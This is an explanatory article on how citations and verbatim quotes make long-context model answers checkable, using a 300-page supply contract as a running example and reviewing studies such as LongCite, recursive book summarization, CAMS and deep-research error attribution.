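# Citations and quotes in long-context model answers: how far they make the answers checkable

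## What citations and quotes let an auditor check

Language models can read documents of several hundred pages in one call and answer questions about them. Many can also cite the place in the document that should support each claim, so a reader who doubts a claim can check that place instead of rereading the document. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, call this property verifiability, a term they took from Wikipedia, where sources must fully support every statement.

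Suppose a model reads a 300-page supply contract to answer a question about ending it early. Its answer makes five claims, each with a citation. An auditor, a person or a second model that checks an answer without redoing the whole task, has ten minutes to check it. At 400 words a page, the contract has 120,000 words and would take eight hours to read at 250 words a minute, so the auditor will read a few hundred words around the citations and little else.

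In this case, the model received the whole contract and returned the whole answer in a single long-context call. A chunked pipeline instead splits the document into pieces, runs a model call on each and merges the results, and it can leave a record of every call. A single long-context call leaves the auditor with little besides the answer, so the auditor has to rely mostly on its citations. Some citations may be quotes, which are passages the model has copied word for word. The cited span is the stretch of source text that a citation points to or quotes.

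Research on such answers developed mostly from work on search. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) reviewed 134 papers on text generation with evidence. Of the approaches that draw on outside sources, 58% retrieve passages before writing, and only 20% use evidence that the user supplies in the prompt, as in the contract case.

### Where a citation points

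The coarsest citation names a document. This narrows the search considerably when the sources are several hundred web pages, but if the only source is a 300-page contract, the auditor still has to search all of it. Even so, Schreieder and colleagues found document-level evidence in 43% of studies and paragraph-level evidence in 40%, compared with 12% for sentences and 2% for single tokens (words or parts of words).

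A citation can also point to a chunk of fixed length. In *LongCite*, a project on citing within a single call, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested chunks of 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words of English, which an auditor can read in half a minute. But each chunk ends wherever the count runs out, often in the middle of a sentence, and the words that matter may be in a neighboring chunk. The researchers preferred sentence ranges. Software numbers every sentence before the model reads the document, and the model then cites, say, sentences 212 to 214. The cited span consists of whole sentences and can be as short as the evidence allows, though the model can also make it longer than necessary.

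A verbatim quote lets the auditor read the evidence in the answer without opening the contract. A sentence number picked at random still leads to a real sentence if it falls within the contract's range, so the sentence's existence is almost no evidence that the model located anything. By contrast, a text search usually finds no match for an invented or altered quote. A match shows only that the contract contains those words, which the next sentence may cancel.

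### The auditor's five questions

An auditor can ask five things about a cited answer, and the later cases take them in this order:

1. Does the cited span exist in the source?
2. Does it fully support the claim?
3. Did the model use it in producing the claim?
4. Does the source hold contrary or further evidence that the answer leaves out?
5. How much work does the checking take?

Software can check without human help whether a cited location or quote exists in the supplied document. If it does, the citation is a valid pointer. A string search through 120,000 words takes well under a second.

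Someone has to read a passage to judge whether it supports a claim. Under the usual test, from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, a passage P supports a statement s if a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, s". Their example is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release of his first solo album in November 1968. The paragraph doesn't give his age, but it supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, because the hearer can do the subtraction. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish claims that match the source word for word, claims that paraphrase it and claims that follow from it logically. Accepting anything that follows logically admits the most claims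 and leaves the most to the auditor's judgement.

Support also comes in degrees. Liu and colleagues define full support as a citation that supports all the information in the statement, and partial support as one that supports some of it while the rest is missing or contradicted. If the answer claims that either party may terminate on 60 days' notice, but the cited clause gives that right only to the supplier, the support is partial. An auditor in a hurry may see the figure 60 and miss the difference. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) reports on a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) exercise with systems that search for passages before they write. Human assessors rated about a quarter of the pairs of sentence and cited passage as partial support.

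A fully supported claim can still be false. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether statements are factual, and leave the quality of the source to other measures. If a schedule to the contract lists a warehouse as 4,000 square metres and the building measures 3,000, the claim that it measures 4,000 is fully supported but false. The error matters a great deal for a question about the warehouse itself, but hardly at all for a question about what the parties agreed, since the contract is the authority on its own terms.

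Whether a cited span supports a claim is a separate question from whether the model used it. Worledge and colleagues distinguish corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support a claim, from contributive attribution, which identifies sources that caused the model to produce it. They defined contributive attribution for training data, by comparison with a model trained without the source. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to text in the prompt by removing a passage and measuring how far the probability of the original answer falls, which takes much less compute. If the model misreads clause 14 and gives the wrong notice period, clause 14 contributed to the claim even though nothing in the contract corroborates it. A source can also corroborate an answer with almost no measured contribution. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model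 Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a page of software documentation which correctly states that a command works in an older version of pandas, a Python library. The page supports the model's answer, but the model may have learned the same fact in training, so removing the page changes little and its measured contribution is near zero.

The citations a model writes into its answer are meant to corroborate its claims. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure*, therefore expect a model to cite the relevant document even when it could state the fact without it. Corroboration does not depend on the model. Worledge and colleagues point out that if another model had produced the same output, the same sources would corroborate it. An auditor therefore needs only the answer and the contract to check support. Checking citation faithfulness, meaning whether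 the model used the cited span to produce the claim, requires running the model again with passages altered or removed.

A model may produce an answer first and then cite a passage that looks like its source, which is known as post-rationalisation. If an auditor has confirmed that the passage supports the claim, this probably does not matter for that claim. It matters for the text the auditor has not read, because a citation found this way gives no reason to think that clauses that count against the answer had any influence on it.

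The question about missing evidence concerns omissions, meaning relevant source text that the answer neither reports nor cites. Suppose clause 14 of a contract sets a notice period of 60 days and an amendment on page 280 raises it to 90. If the answer gives 60 days and cites clause 14, an auditor who checks that clause will find 60 days there and won't discover the amendment, however carefully they read it. Formal definitions of support can exclude such cases by assumption. Worledge and colleagues assume that the source does not contradict itself, because any claim would follow from one that did, but a contract with amendments often contradicts itself.

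Researchers can measure part of the problem if they know beforehand which passages bear on a question. Evidence recall is the share of those passages that an answer cites, and Buchmann and Gurevych chose test questions for which the complete evidence is known. Evidence recall matters most when one passage is not enough. Worledge and colleagues give the example of claims about a drug's efficacy, which may require all the relevant studies. An auditor with a new contract has no list of relevant passages, and even a list of supporting passages would omit the amendment on page 280, because it contradicts the claim.

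An auditor can easily check in ten minutes whether five cited spans of fifty words each support the answer, but ruling out an omission could take the full eight hours. Searching the contract for "notice" and "amend" would be much quicker and would probably catch the change on page 280, though it would miss a change that used neither word.

### Scoring the citations in an answer

There are many metrics for comparing models, and Schreieder and colleagues counted 300 in the 134 papers they reviewed. Two common ones are citation recall and citation precision, which Liu and colleagues defined for search engines that write answers. Zhang and colleagues adapted both to long documents for their benchmark, LongBench-Cite.

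In their version, citation recall starts from the statements. The judge joins together all the spans that a statement cites and gives the statement 1 if the joined text fully supports it, 0.5 if it partially supports it and 0 if it does not support it. A statement without a citation gets 0, unless it merely opens the answer, makes a transition or sums up, in which case it needs no citation and gets 1. Citation precision starts from the citations. Each one counts if its span supports at least part of its statement. Then

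R = (sum of the statement scores) / (number of statements)

P = (citations that support at least part of their statement) / (number of citations)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so a low value of either pulls it down. Take a shorter answer about the same contract, with four statements and five citations:

| Statement | Cited sentences | What they contain | Statement score | Citations that count |
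|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier may terminate on 60 days' notice. | 212 | The right and the period | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Late payment carries 8% interest and a £500 fee. | 340 and 97 | 340: the interest rate, but no fee; 97: a definition of "business day" | 0.5 | 1 of 2 |
| Liability stops at £2 million, except for data breaches. | 415 and 602 | 415: the limit; 602: the exception | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Scots law governs the contract. | none | | 0 | |

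Recall is 2.5/4 = 0.625, precision is 4/5 = 0.8, and F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.625 / 1.425, or about 0.70. The uncited statement about Scots law lowers recall but does not affect precision.

Suppose the model instead cites the whole contract after every statement, and that the contract names Scots law but never mentions a £500 fee. Three statements then have full support and the one on late payment has partial support, so recall is 3.5/4 = 0.875. Each citation supports at least part of its statement, so precision is 1. F1 rises by a third to 0.93, but the auditor now has to read 120,000 words to check each claim.

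Precision penalises indiscriminate citing. Liu and colleagues observe that an answer citing every page on the Internet would have high recall but low precision, since most of the pages would support none of its claims. But the penalty applies only when each page counts as a separate citation, so an answer can avoid it by citing one span that contains everything. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report citation length, the average number of tokens in the cited spans. Citing the whole contract would give a six-digit token count, compared with a few dozen for sentence 212.

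Their rule that summary sentences need no citation leaves another gap. If the answer also included "In summary, these terms favour the supplier", a judge who follows the rule would probably treat the sentence as a summary and give it 1, raising recall from 0.625 to 0.70. Yet this may well be the sentence the client acts on, and no citation supports it.

Comparing scores across studies also needs care because the rules for partial support vary. Liu and colleagues give a statement credit in recall only if its citations fully support it. In precision, they count a partially supporting citation only if the statement's citations together support it fully and none of them does so alone. Under those rules, the citation for the interest rate no longer counts, so the answer in the table has a recall of 2/4 and a precision of 3/5, and its F1 drops from 0.70 to 0.55. The NIST exercise gives a partially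 supporting citation half a point in precision, according to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026).

When Liu and colleagues applied their rules to four commercial search engines in early 2023, average recall was 51.5% and average precision 74.5%. Those systems are long out of date, and they searched the web rather than reading one supplied document. Another finding may still hold: the answers that people rated as more helpful often had inaccurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96 between precision and perceived usefulness. Liu and colleagues suggest this happened because some engines copied closely from the pages they cited, which makes a statement easy to support but often irrelevant. Four systems are few for a correlation, but the result still gives an auditor a reason not to rely on how helpful the five claims sound when deciding which to check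 first.

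## Chunked pipelines and the records they leave

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI set out to summarise whole novels with GPT-3, the company's language model of the time. The novels averaged more than 100,000 words, too long for a single call to a model that could take in 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, so the researchers built a chunked pipeline. They mainly wanted a way for people to judge a model's work on tasks that people have no time to check directly.

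### Two hundred summaries of one book

Software cuts the book into pieces of about 600 tokens, breaking at chapters or blank lines where it can. The model summarises each piece in at most 128 tokens. The software then joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, the same model summarises the joined text, and the process repeats until one summary is left. An average book has about 200 pieces, about 20 summaries on the level above them, and usually one more level before the final summary. The model receives the book's own text only when it summarises the original pieces.

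Labellers judged each summary only against the text the model had received for it, so they did not need to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting data on whole books without the tree would have cost over 50 times as much per example. They also claim that a person with the tree can trace a relatively isolated fact in the final summary back to the original text.

One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* abruptly mentions a woman named Laura who has aggressive breast cancer, and never explains who she is. A reader with the tree could trace this detail by finding the summary one level down that mentions Laura, then repeating the search at each lower level until they reached the passage in the memoir. They would read at most about 1,500 words per level. Another summary of the same book describes Obama's first term as marked by political polarisation. That description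 presumably draws on dozens of passages, and the tree gives the reader no single path to follow.

The researchers tested the finished system on the 40 most popular books of 2020, with two labellers reading each one. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 and over 15% scored 5, but the average was well below that of summaries written by people. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the individual steps, because errors from every level end up in the final text. These scores are now dated, since current models can read most novels in one call, but the idea of checking a large task through small steps remains more relevant.

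### What a small input guarantees

The case for chunking as an aid to auditing rests on four claims: each call's input is short enough to reread, a call cannot draw on document text outside its input, an auditor can trace an error to a stage of the pipeline, and every chunk leaves a record, even if the chunk contains nothing relevant.

In the book pipeline, the model receives each passage with as many summaries of earlier pieces as fit, because a passage from chapter 20 makes little sense alone. With 600 tokens of novel and 128 for the new summary, there is room for about ten. A person can read the whole input in six minutes. But at the higher levels, a model wrote all of that input. A labeller who gives a merged summary full marks has found only that it agrees with the summaries below it, and any of those may be wrong about the book.

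A model's output depends on its weights, its input and usually some randomness, so if the input leaves out page 212 of the supply contract, the wording of that page cannot directly affect the output. An auditor can establish this from the record of the call, without rerunning anything. In a single long-context call, any of the 300 pages may influence any claim, and only further experiments can narrow down which ones did.

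Content can still reach a call by other routes. Summaries of earlier pieces carry over content from those pages, along with any mistakes. The model can also draw on its training. Wu and colleagues used recent books for their main test because GPT-3 had not seen them. They also tested on BookSum, a separate set of book summaries, but could not rule out an overlap with GPT-3's training data. They read through the trees and concluded that the summaries mostly followed the structure of the text, not the model's memory of it. A supply contract is probably private, but its standard clauses resemble thousands of published ones, so a model might report a 30-day period for remedying a breach simply because such periods are common. Requiring a quote would catch most inventions of this kind.

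The restriction narrows the possible sources of a finding to one piece and no further. Within that piece, post-rationalisation remains possible.

### Answers with nothing to cite

Suppose the client asks whether any clause of the contract allows termination without notice, and a single long-context call answers no. Few contracts contain a sentence that establishes this, so the model has no proof to cite. It may cite clause 14, which requires 60 days' notice. That citation is valid, but it supports only a claim about clause 14. If the model cites nothing, the LongCite scoring rules give the statement 0 for citation recall, the same score as an invented claim.

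A chunked pipeline could split the contract into sixty pieces of five pages, about 2,000 words each. Every call receives the question and one piece, and must return either a relevant quote or the words "nothing found". The records might look like this:

| Calls | Pages | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 1 to 40 | Nothing found (8 records) |
| 9 | 41 to 45 | Clause 14 requires 60 days' notice, with quote |
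| 10 to 55 | 46 to 275 | Nothing found (46 records) |
| 56 | 276 to 280 | An amendment raises the period to 90 days, with quote |
| 57 to 60 | 281 to 300 | Nothing found (4 records) |

The auditor now has sixty findings. Software can confirm that the page ranges cover the whole contract and that no call failed or stopped early. The auditor can check the two quotes in a minute and has time to reread one of the other 58 pieces, which takes eight minutes. If the call on one of those 58 pieces missed a clause, a piece chosen at random has a 1 in 58 chance of containing it.

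So the records show that a model received every page together with this question, but not that it read every page correctly. They also make a second check easy to organise. A different model can go through the same sixty pieces, and the auditor can read only those on which the two disagree. Two models may well miss the same oddly worded clause, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

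The value of "nothing found" also depends on what the model was asked to look for. The book pipeline leaves a record for every piece, but each record is a general summary that keeps perhaps a fifth of the text. If a contract summary of that kind does not mention termination, the model may have left the clause out to make room for other details. An auditor needs records of calls that included the actual question, and each new question from the client requires another sixty calls.

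### What sixty calls can miss

Each call can overlook a relevant clause or report an irrelevant one. If 2% of calls raise a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in sixty calls is about 70% (1 − 0.98⁶⁰). False alarms are easy to dismiss because each comes with a quote that the auditor can read. But when a call overlooks a clause, it leaves the same record as it would for a page with no relevant clauses.

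Splitting the document adds errors that even a more careful model would make. Wu and colleagues describe a passage in *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. They also mention mystery novels, where an early detail becomes important only later, and love or resentment that builds through hints too small to be kept in any chapter summary.

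Cross-references in contracts cause a similar problem. Suppose page 212 of the contract reads "Clause 14 does not apply after a change of control". The call that receives page 212 does not receive clause 14, so nothing in its input shows that the clause concerns notice. The call that receives clause 14 finds a notice requirement and reports it. Together the two pages may well allow termination without notice, but neither call's input shows this, and the merged answer is a confident no. Overlapping the pieces would not help, because the two passages are more than 160 pages apart. The results also depend on where the software cuts the text. In the book pipeline, moving the boundaries changed the final summaries considerably.

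The merge is another model call, which can make its own errors. A line of code can merge sixty records of "nothing found", but someone or something has to judge whether the 60-day clause or the 90-day amendment prevails, and a model making that judgement may omit one of them. If each of the sixty calls also adds 50 words of explanation, the auditor needs twelve minutes to read all 3,000 words.

The LongCite researchers tested whether the extra calls yield better citations by comparing citing in one pass with citing in several steps.

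### Sending source text up the tree

A merge call that receives only summaries cannot correct them. Repeated merging can also amplify invented content, according to Ou and Lapata (2025) in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*. To counter this, they feed passages from the source into the next merge, either alongside the summaries or in place of them. They tried choosing the passages with a model trained to extract key sentences, with a search that used the summary as its query, and with citations. In the citation method, the model cites passages after each sentence of its summary, and the pipeline keeps those cited most often.

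Ou and Lapata ran these variants with two Llama 3.1 models on 151 sets of US court documents and 194 recent books, all longer than 100,000 tokens. They scored each summary on how well its facts matched those in an expert's summary. With the larger model, plain merging scored 42.2 on the books. Adding extracted sentences raised this to 45.6, but adding cited passages lowered it to 40.8. On the court documents the scores were 48.2, 49.7 and 46.8, in the same order. Citations were the weakest way of choosing what to pass to the next merging step, and Ou and Lapata found it hard to get accurate ones from the model.

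Cited passages did worst when they replaced the summaries. On the books, the resulting summaries' match with the expert summaries fell to 21.8, about half the score for plain merging. But their score on AlignScore, an automatic measure of agreement with the source text, rose from 57.8 to 78.4. They stayed close to the book, so an auditor who checked only whether the source supported each sentence would have preferred them, even though they left out much of the story and dwelt on casual dialogue and descriptions of scenes.

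The researchers also checked the claims for one novel by hand. They found 72.7% correct with extracted sentences alongside the summaries, and 59.1% with plain merging. Those percentages would fit about 22 claims per summary, which would make the difference three claims. The automatic scores are better evidence because they cover 345 documents, and the gains in those scores are modest.

### Claims that keep their quotes

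Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, goes further and attaches a source to every claim from the start. The paper's system, CAMS, summarises several news articles about the same event. A model breaks each article into short claims and copies the words that support each one. Software searches the article for those words, stores their position, and discards the claim if it finds no close match. The system then groups claims that state the same fact, marks pairs that contradict each other, and selects the groups worth reporting. A model writes the summary from the selected claims and must end each sentence with the identifiers of the groups it used. Finally, the system drops sentences that their quotes do not appear to support.

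Every sentence that survives therefore leads to at least one real passage, however badly the models perform, because software looks up the position in a stored table. Guan calls this the provenance invariant. He is explicit that it guarantees a short passage to read and does not guarantee that the passage supports the sentence. He lists five ways in which support can still fail, and measured how often the stages concerned go wrong:

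| What can go wrong | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| The quote does not support the claim | 10% of claims, 6% after filtering |
| The claim fills in a wrong person, time or place | 12% of claims |
| Software finds the same words in the wrong part of the article | 4% of quotes |
| The system groups claims that are not equivalent | 3% over-merging |
| A model misjudges whether two claims contradict each other | 19% of flagged pairs are wrong; 35% of real contradictions go unflagged |

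The last row covers only part of the problem, since the system also relies on models to judge support. Guan also reports that the extracted claims cover 81% of the important facts in the reference summaries. The other 19% are missing before selection begins, and no later stage checks for them.

Three annotators checked 255 claims per system. They took 9 seconds to check a CAMS claim and 31 seconds to check a claim from a single call that cited whole passages. They judged 89% of the CAMS claims and 68% of the single-call claims fully supported. Most of the time saved came from shorter citations, since claims from another system that cited parts of sentences took 14 seconds to check. The annotators saw only each claim and its cited text, so they could not notice omissions.

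CAMS costs about eight times as much as the single call and takes 65 seconds longer, but it saves time overall once a reader checks three claims. These figures come from sets of articles that total about 1,200 words, which a person can read in five minutes. The contract is a hundred times longer, and extracting claims costs more as the source gets longer.

Guan also tested a version that kept the same claims but added citations after writing the summary. Citation precision fell only from 84% to 79%, but 11% of the sentences had no citation, and the rest cited fewer passages each. Choosing the sources before writing mainly ensured that every sentence had a citation, and did less to make the citations accurate.

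The contradictions that CAMS marks may be more useful for a contract. In one set of articles about a drug recall, a company blamed an outside supplier for an impurity, while investigators traced it to the company's own plant in Ohio. CAMS recorded both accounts and the conflict between them. The single call mentioned only the supplier, with a citation. Across 245 news stories, CAMS reported both sides of 61% of the known conflicts, while the single call did so for 18%. A 60-day clause and a 90-day amendment conflict in a similar way, but a system tested only on English news might not recognise it.

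### Finding the stage that made the mistake

A pipeline's records should also show where an error entered. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (*Who is the Agent to Blame?*, 2026) tested this on three deep-research systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. These systems divide the work among agents, each a model with its own task. Some agents summarise web pages, others turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report.

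The researchers compare each sentence an agent writes with the input the agent received. If the input does not support the sentence, they count it as a hallucination. Otherwise, they check whether the agent relied on material that had no citation, left the sentence uncited, or cited only some of the sources it needed. To find where an error in the final report began, they check the orchestrator first. If its own step was sound, they move down to the agent that supplied the material, and continue until they find a fault or reach a web page.

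For AI-Q, a system from the chipmaker Nvidia, the results were:

| Stage | Sampled items with a mistake | Share of final-report errors that start here |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts from a single page | 3.8% | none |
| Summaries of several search results | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Research notes | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |

All three systems handled single documents well, with mistake rates between 0.9% and 14.9%. Almost every stage that combined several sources did much worse. This fits the pattern in book summaries, where errors build up as the pipeline merges. Most of the errors in AI-Q's final report arose in the last merge, which is the hardest step to reconstruct for a reader who has only the final report.

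The shares should be read with caution. The notes contain far more mistakes than the orchestrator's text but account for few of the final errors, partly because the orchestrator does not use every note and partly because the search stops at the first fault it meets on the way down. If the notes garble a figure and the orchestrator then loses the citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The judging is also done by a model, which agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences. An auditor can use the method to decide where to look first, but should reread the inputs before attributing a particular error to a stage.

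About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were hallucinations. In the rest, the agent's input supported the sentence, and the problem was the citation. So when a citation in such a report fails, the claim often has support somewhere in the records, and an auditor who has them can look for it.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two repairs based on their findings. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the web pages in place of the research notes. The other added an instruction not to use information without a citation. Each raised citation recall by about 5 points, from 64.5% to just under 70%, and barely changed the reports' quality score. The test had 50 questions and standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. In Ou and Lapata's experiments, replacing summaries with source text made the results less complete. The extracts may not have caused that problem here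 because the notes had already determined which pages to draw on.

### When the model writes its own pipeline

In all these systems, engineers decide beforehand which call receives which text. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model decide. Their software stores the document as a variable in a programming environment and at first gives the model little more than the document's length and instructions for accessing it. The model writes code to look at parts of the document, cut it up and send pieces to further model calls. It stores their answers in other variables, then either returns one of those variables as the final answer or writes the final answer itself.

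The method did well on tasks that require attention to the whole input. On a test in which almost every line affects the answer, GPT-5 scored 44% alone and 56% as a recursive model. On a harder version that requires comparing pairs of entries, its score rose from 0.1 to 58. On the first test, the average cost per question rose from $0.14 to $0.43, and costs varied widely because some runs went on for a long time without finding an answer.

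A saved trace of such a run contains the code, the pieces that the code selected, and the prompts and answers of the further calls, so an auditor can work out exactly which pages a model received. But full coverage is no longer guaranteed. Although the standard instructions are to look through the entire document, the researchers observed that the model often uses prior knowledge to narrow down what it sends on. On a test with 1,000 documents per question, the average run cost $0.99. The researchers estimated that passing all the documents through the cheaper model that handled the further calls would have cost $1.50 to $2.75, so the average run very probably left some of them unread. Skipping documents makes sense when a few of them contain the answer, but it is a poor way to establish that no clause allows something, because such a clause could be in an unread document.

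Suppose the model searches the contract for "terminate" and "notice" and sends only the matching pages to later model calls. Page 212 says that clause 14 does not apply after a change of control, but it contains neither word, so no later call would receive it. The auditor can discover this from the code, whereas a single long-context call leaves no comparable record of what the model overlooked.

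Reading the trace takes some skill. In one example from the standard instructions, a comment describes five chunks, but the code below it makes ten. Each further call in that example is supposed to answer only if the model is confident, so an empty reply could mean that the pages contain nothing relevant or that the model was unsure. The researchers also saw models return a plan for answering the question as the final answer. For the termination question, the auditor should start with the line of code that selects the pages, since a "no" is weak evidence about any page that line left out.

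## LongCite and citing sentences in a single pass

A chunked pipeline makes extra model calls for every document and every new question. LongCite, which researchers at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI released in 2024, makes its extra calls in advance to produce thousands of sample answers with citations. A small model trained on these samples can then write an answer and its citations in a single call.

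### Numbered sentences

The model receives the document with its sentences already numbered. It writes its answer as a series of statements, encloses each in a pair of tags, and adds the numbers of the sentences that support it, such as [12] for a single sentence or [6-8] for a run of three. The tags show which statement a citation belongs to, and the model's placement of them determines where one statement ends and the next begins. A program can then print the cited sentences beside each statement, so the auditor doesn't have to look them up.

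A general-purpose model can attempt to cite sentences in a single pass when given instructions and one worked example. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models this way. The three commercial ones, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and GLM-4, reached a citation F1 between 65 and 67, but they cited a lot of text, with GPT-4o's spans averaging 220 tokens, or about six sentences. Small open models did far worse, with Llama 3.1 8B scoring 19.7. Open models often broke the citation format or found no evidence to cite.

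Asking for citations also made the answers less correct. GPT-4o's correctness score fell from 78.2 to 69.4, and on summaries of government reports it fell from 61.3 to 46.0. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the format, which differs from the answers the models learned to write in training. To fix this, they trained models on answers that included citations.

### Training examples, from coarse to fine

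They needed long documents with questions, answers and exact citations, and they had GLM-4 produce almost all of it. Their pipeline, called Coarse to Fine, has four steps:

1. GLM-4 reads a document and proposes a question, then answers it in a separate call without citing anything.
2. Software cuts the document into chunks of 128 tokens and searches them with each sentence of the answer. It passes about 40 chunks to GLM-4 along with the question and answer. GLM-4 divides the answer into statements and cites chunks for each.
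3. Software joins each cited chunk to its two neighbours, which restores any sentence cut at a boundary, and numbers the complete sentences. GLM-4 picks out those that support the statement or reports that it found none.
4. Software discards an example if fewer than 20% of its statements have citations, on the assumption that such an answer draws on GLM-4's own knowledge.

This left 44,600 examples from 50,000 documents of up to 128,000 tokens, mainly in English and Chinese. The researchers mixed them with 76,000 ordinary training examples and trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B, to produce LongCite-8B and LongCite-9B. Training took 18 hours on 32 graphics processors.

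The form of the citations in the training data affected how well the models learned. When the researchers built the data by retrieving single sentences directly, the citations were strings of scattered numbers such as [3][7][15]. LongCite-9B trained on this data had an F1 of 50.1 on the hardest part of the test, compared with 63.6 when it was trained on ranges of sentences.

In every training example, GLM-4 wrote the answer before the pipeline looked for sources. The citations are therefore post-rationalised, and a model trained on them could learn to write a claim first and then find sentences that match it. LongCite generates the answer and its citations in a single pass, but the cited sentences still may not have shaped the answer.

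There is some evidence that training with citations also improved the answers themselves. LongCite-8B scored 71.7 for correctness, while the same base model scored 67.6 after training on the same questions and answers without citations. Zhang and colleagues compared answers from the two versions of the 9B model by hand and found that the version without citations relied heavily on the beginning of the document, while LongCite-9B drew more evenly on the whole document. They suggest that the sentence numbers already in the answer help the model keep track of which parts it has covered. This is plausible, but they illustrate it with only three cases and did not test it separately.

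### LongBench-Cite and its judge

To compare models, the researchers assembled LongBench-Cite from 1,000 questions in existing tests. The last two columns give citation F1:

| Task | Questions | Average length of input | GPT-4o | LongCite-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about one document | 350 | 4,559 English words or 6,701 Chinese characters | 80.6 | 80.8 |
| Questions across Wikipedia articles | 200 | 9,151 words | 53.4 | 60.3 |
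| Questions across Chinese search results | 200 | 15,768 characters | 67.4 | 73.1 |
| Summaries of US government reports | 200 | 8,734 words | 79.8 | 78.5 |
| Real users' requests (LongBench-Chat) | 50 | 35,571 words or characters | 46.7 | 67.4 |
| Average of the five tasks | | | 65.6 | 72.0 |

LongCite-8B's 6.4-point lead over GPT-4o was notable in 2024 for such a small model, and its cited spans averaged 85 tokens, compared with 220 for GPT-4o. But each task counts equally in the average, so nearly two-thirds of the lead comes from the 50 requests in LongBench-Chat. Those requests have the longest inputs and are the most similar to the supply contract, but the sample is small. On government reports, GPT-4o was slightly ahead. Zhang and colleagues attribute the commercial models' advantage there to their longer spans, which are more likely to contain something that supports the claim.

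GPT-4o also judged the citations, including those in its own answers. To check its judgements, the researchers labelled 150 LongBench-Chat answers by hand, with 1,064 statements and 909 citations. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels on 75.0% of the judgements of full, partial or no support, and on 88.8% of the judgements of whether a single citation was relevant. It ranked the three models in the sample in the same order as the human labels but was stricter, giving LongCite-8B an F1 of 67.4, compared with 82.6 from the human labels. The main cause was cited sentences containing words such as "he" or "our method", whose meaning depends on an earlier sentence. None of the 150 answers came from GPT-4o, so the researchers had no human labels against which to check its own F1 of 65.6.

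### Better citations, worse answers

LongCite-8B also beat the pipeline that produced its training data, which scored 65.8 on the same test. To see how each way of citing affects correctness, the researchers ran several of them on one model, GLM-4. "Correctness kept" is the correctness score as a share of GLM-4's score without citations.

| How GLM-4 cited | Citation F1 | Correctness kept | Average span |
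|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document, answer and citations in one pass | 65.4 | 95% | 169 tokens |
| Retrieved sentences only, in one pass | 79.1 | 79% | 48 tokens |
| Answer first, then citations from the whole document | 57.3 | 100% | 147 tokens |
| Answer first, then Coarse to Fine | 65.8 | 100% | 89 tokens |

The additional calls in Coarse to Fine raised F1 by only 0.4 points over the single pass. Their main benefits were that the answer stayed the same, because the later steps only add citations, and that the spans were about half as long.

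Retrieval produced the best citations but the least correct answers. This method searches the document for the 40 or so sentences that best match the question and gives GLM-4 only those. With so little text, the model can easily find the sentence behind each claim, but it cannot report anything the search missed. Both effects were strongest in the summaries of government reports, where citation F1 rose to 91.1, the highest score of any method on any task, while correctness fell from 65.9 to 29.0. Ou and Lapata's summaries built from cited passages alone were also well supported but incomplete. On the Chinese search results, retrieval did not reduce correctness, presumably because a few sentences were enough to answer the question.

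Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych (2024), in *Attribute or Abstain*, compared similar methods on six sets of documents that average between 1,300 and 8,500 words. For GPT-4, the average scores were:

| Method | Evidence quality | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Citing while answering | 60.3 | 55.0 |
| Answering first, then searching for evidence | 47.2 | 54.8 |
| Retrieving first, then answering | 44.0 | 49.0 |

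Here retrieval made both the evidence and the answers worse. One likely reason is that the model didn't choose the evidence. Whatever the search returned, usually two paragraphs, counted as the citation. The scoring also differs. On three of the six datasets, Buchmann and colleagues compared the evidence with passages that people had marked beforehand, so a search that returned the wrong paragraphs scored badly even if the answer agreed with those paragraphs.

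On the other three datasets they checked, as LongCite did, whether the evidence supports the answer. LongCite's trade-off reappears only for questions about scientific papers, where retrieval raised the share of supported answers from 76% to 83% but lowered answer quality from 68 to 56. For Wikipedia questions and government reports, retrieval gave worse evidence than citing did. So the benefit of retrieval depends heavily on how the search works and how much it returns. These results also come from single runs, with at most 100 questions per dataset for GPT-4.

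One dataset consists of contracts averaging only 1,700 words. The model has to decide whether a contract supports a given statement and cite the relevant paragraphs. GPT-4 scored 64 for evidence when it cited while answering, 59 when retrieval came first and 50 when retrieval came after the answer. Small open models fared differently, with Mistral 7B averaging 26.3 across all six datasets when it cited while answering and 46.2 when a search engine found the evidence afterwards.

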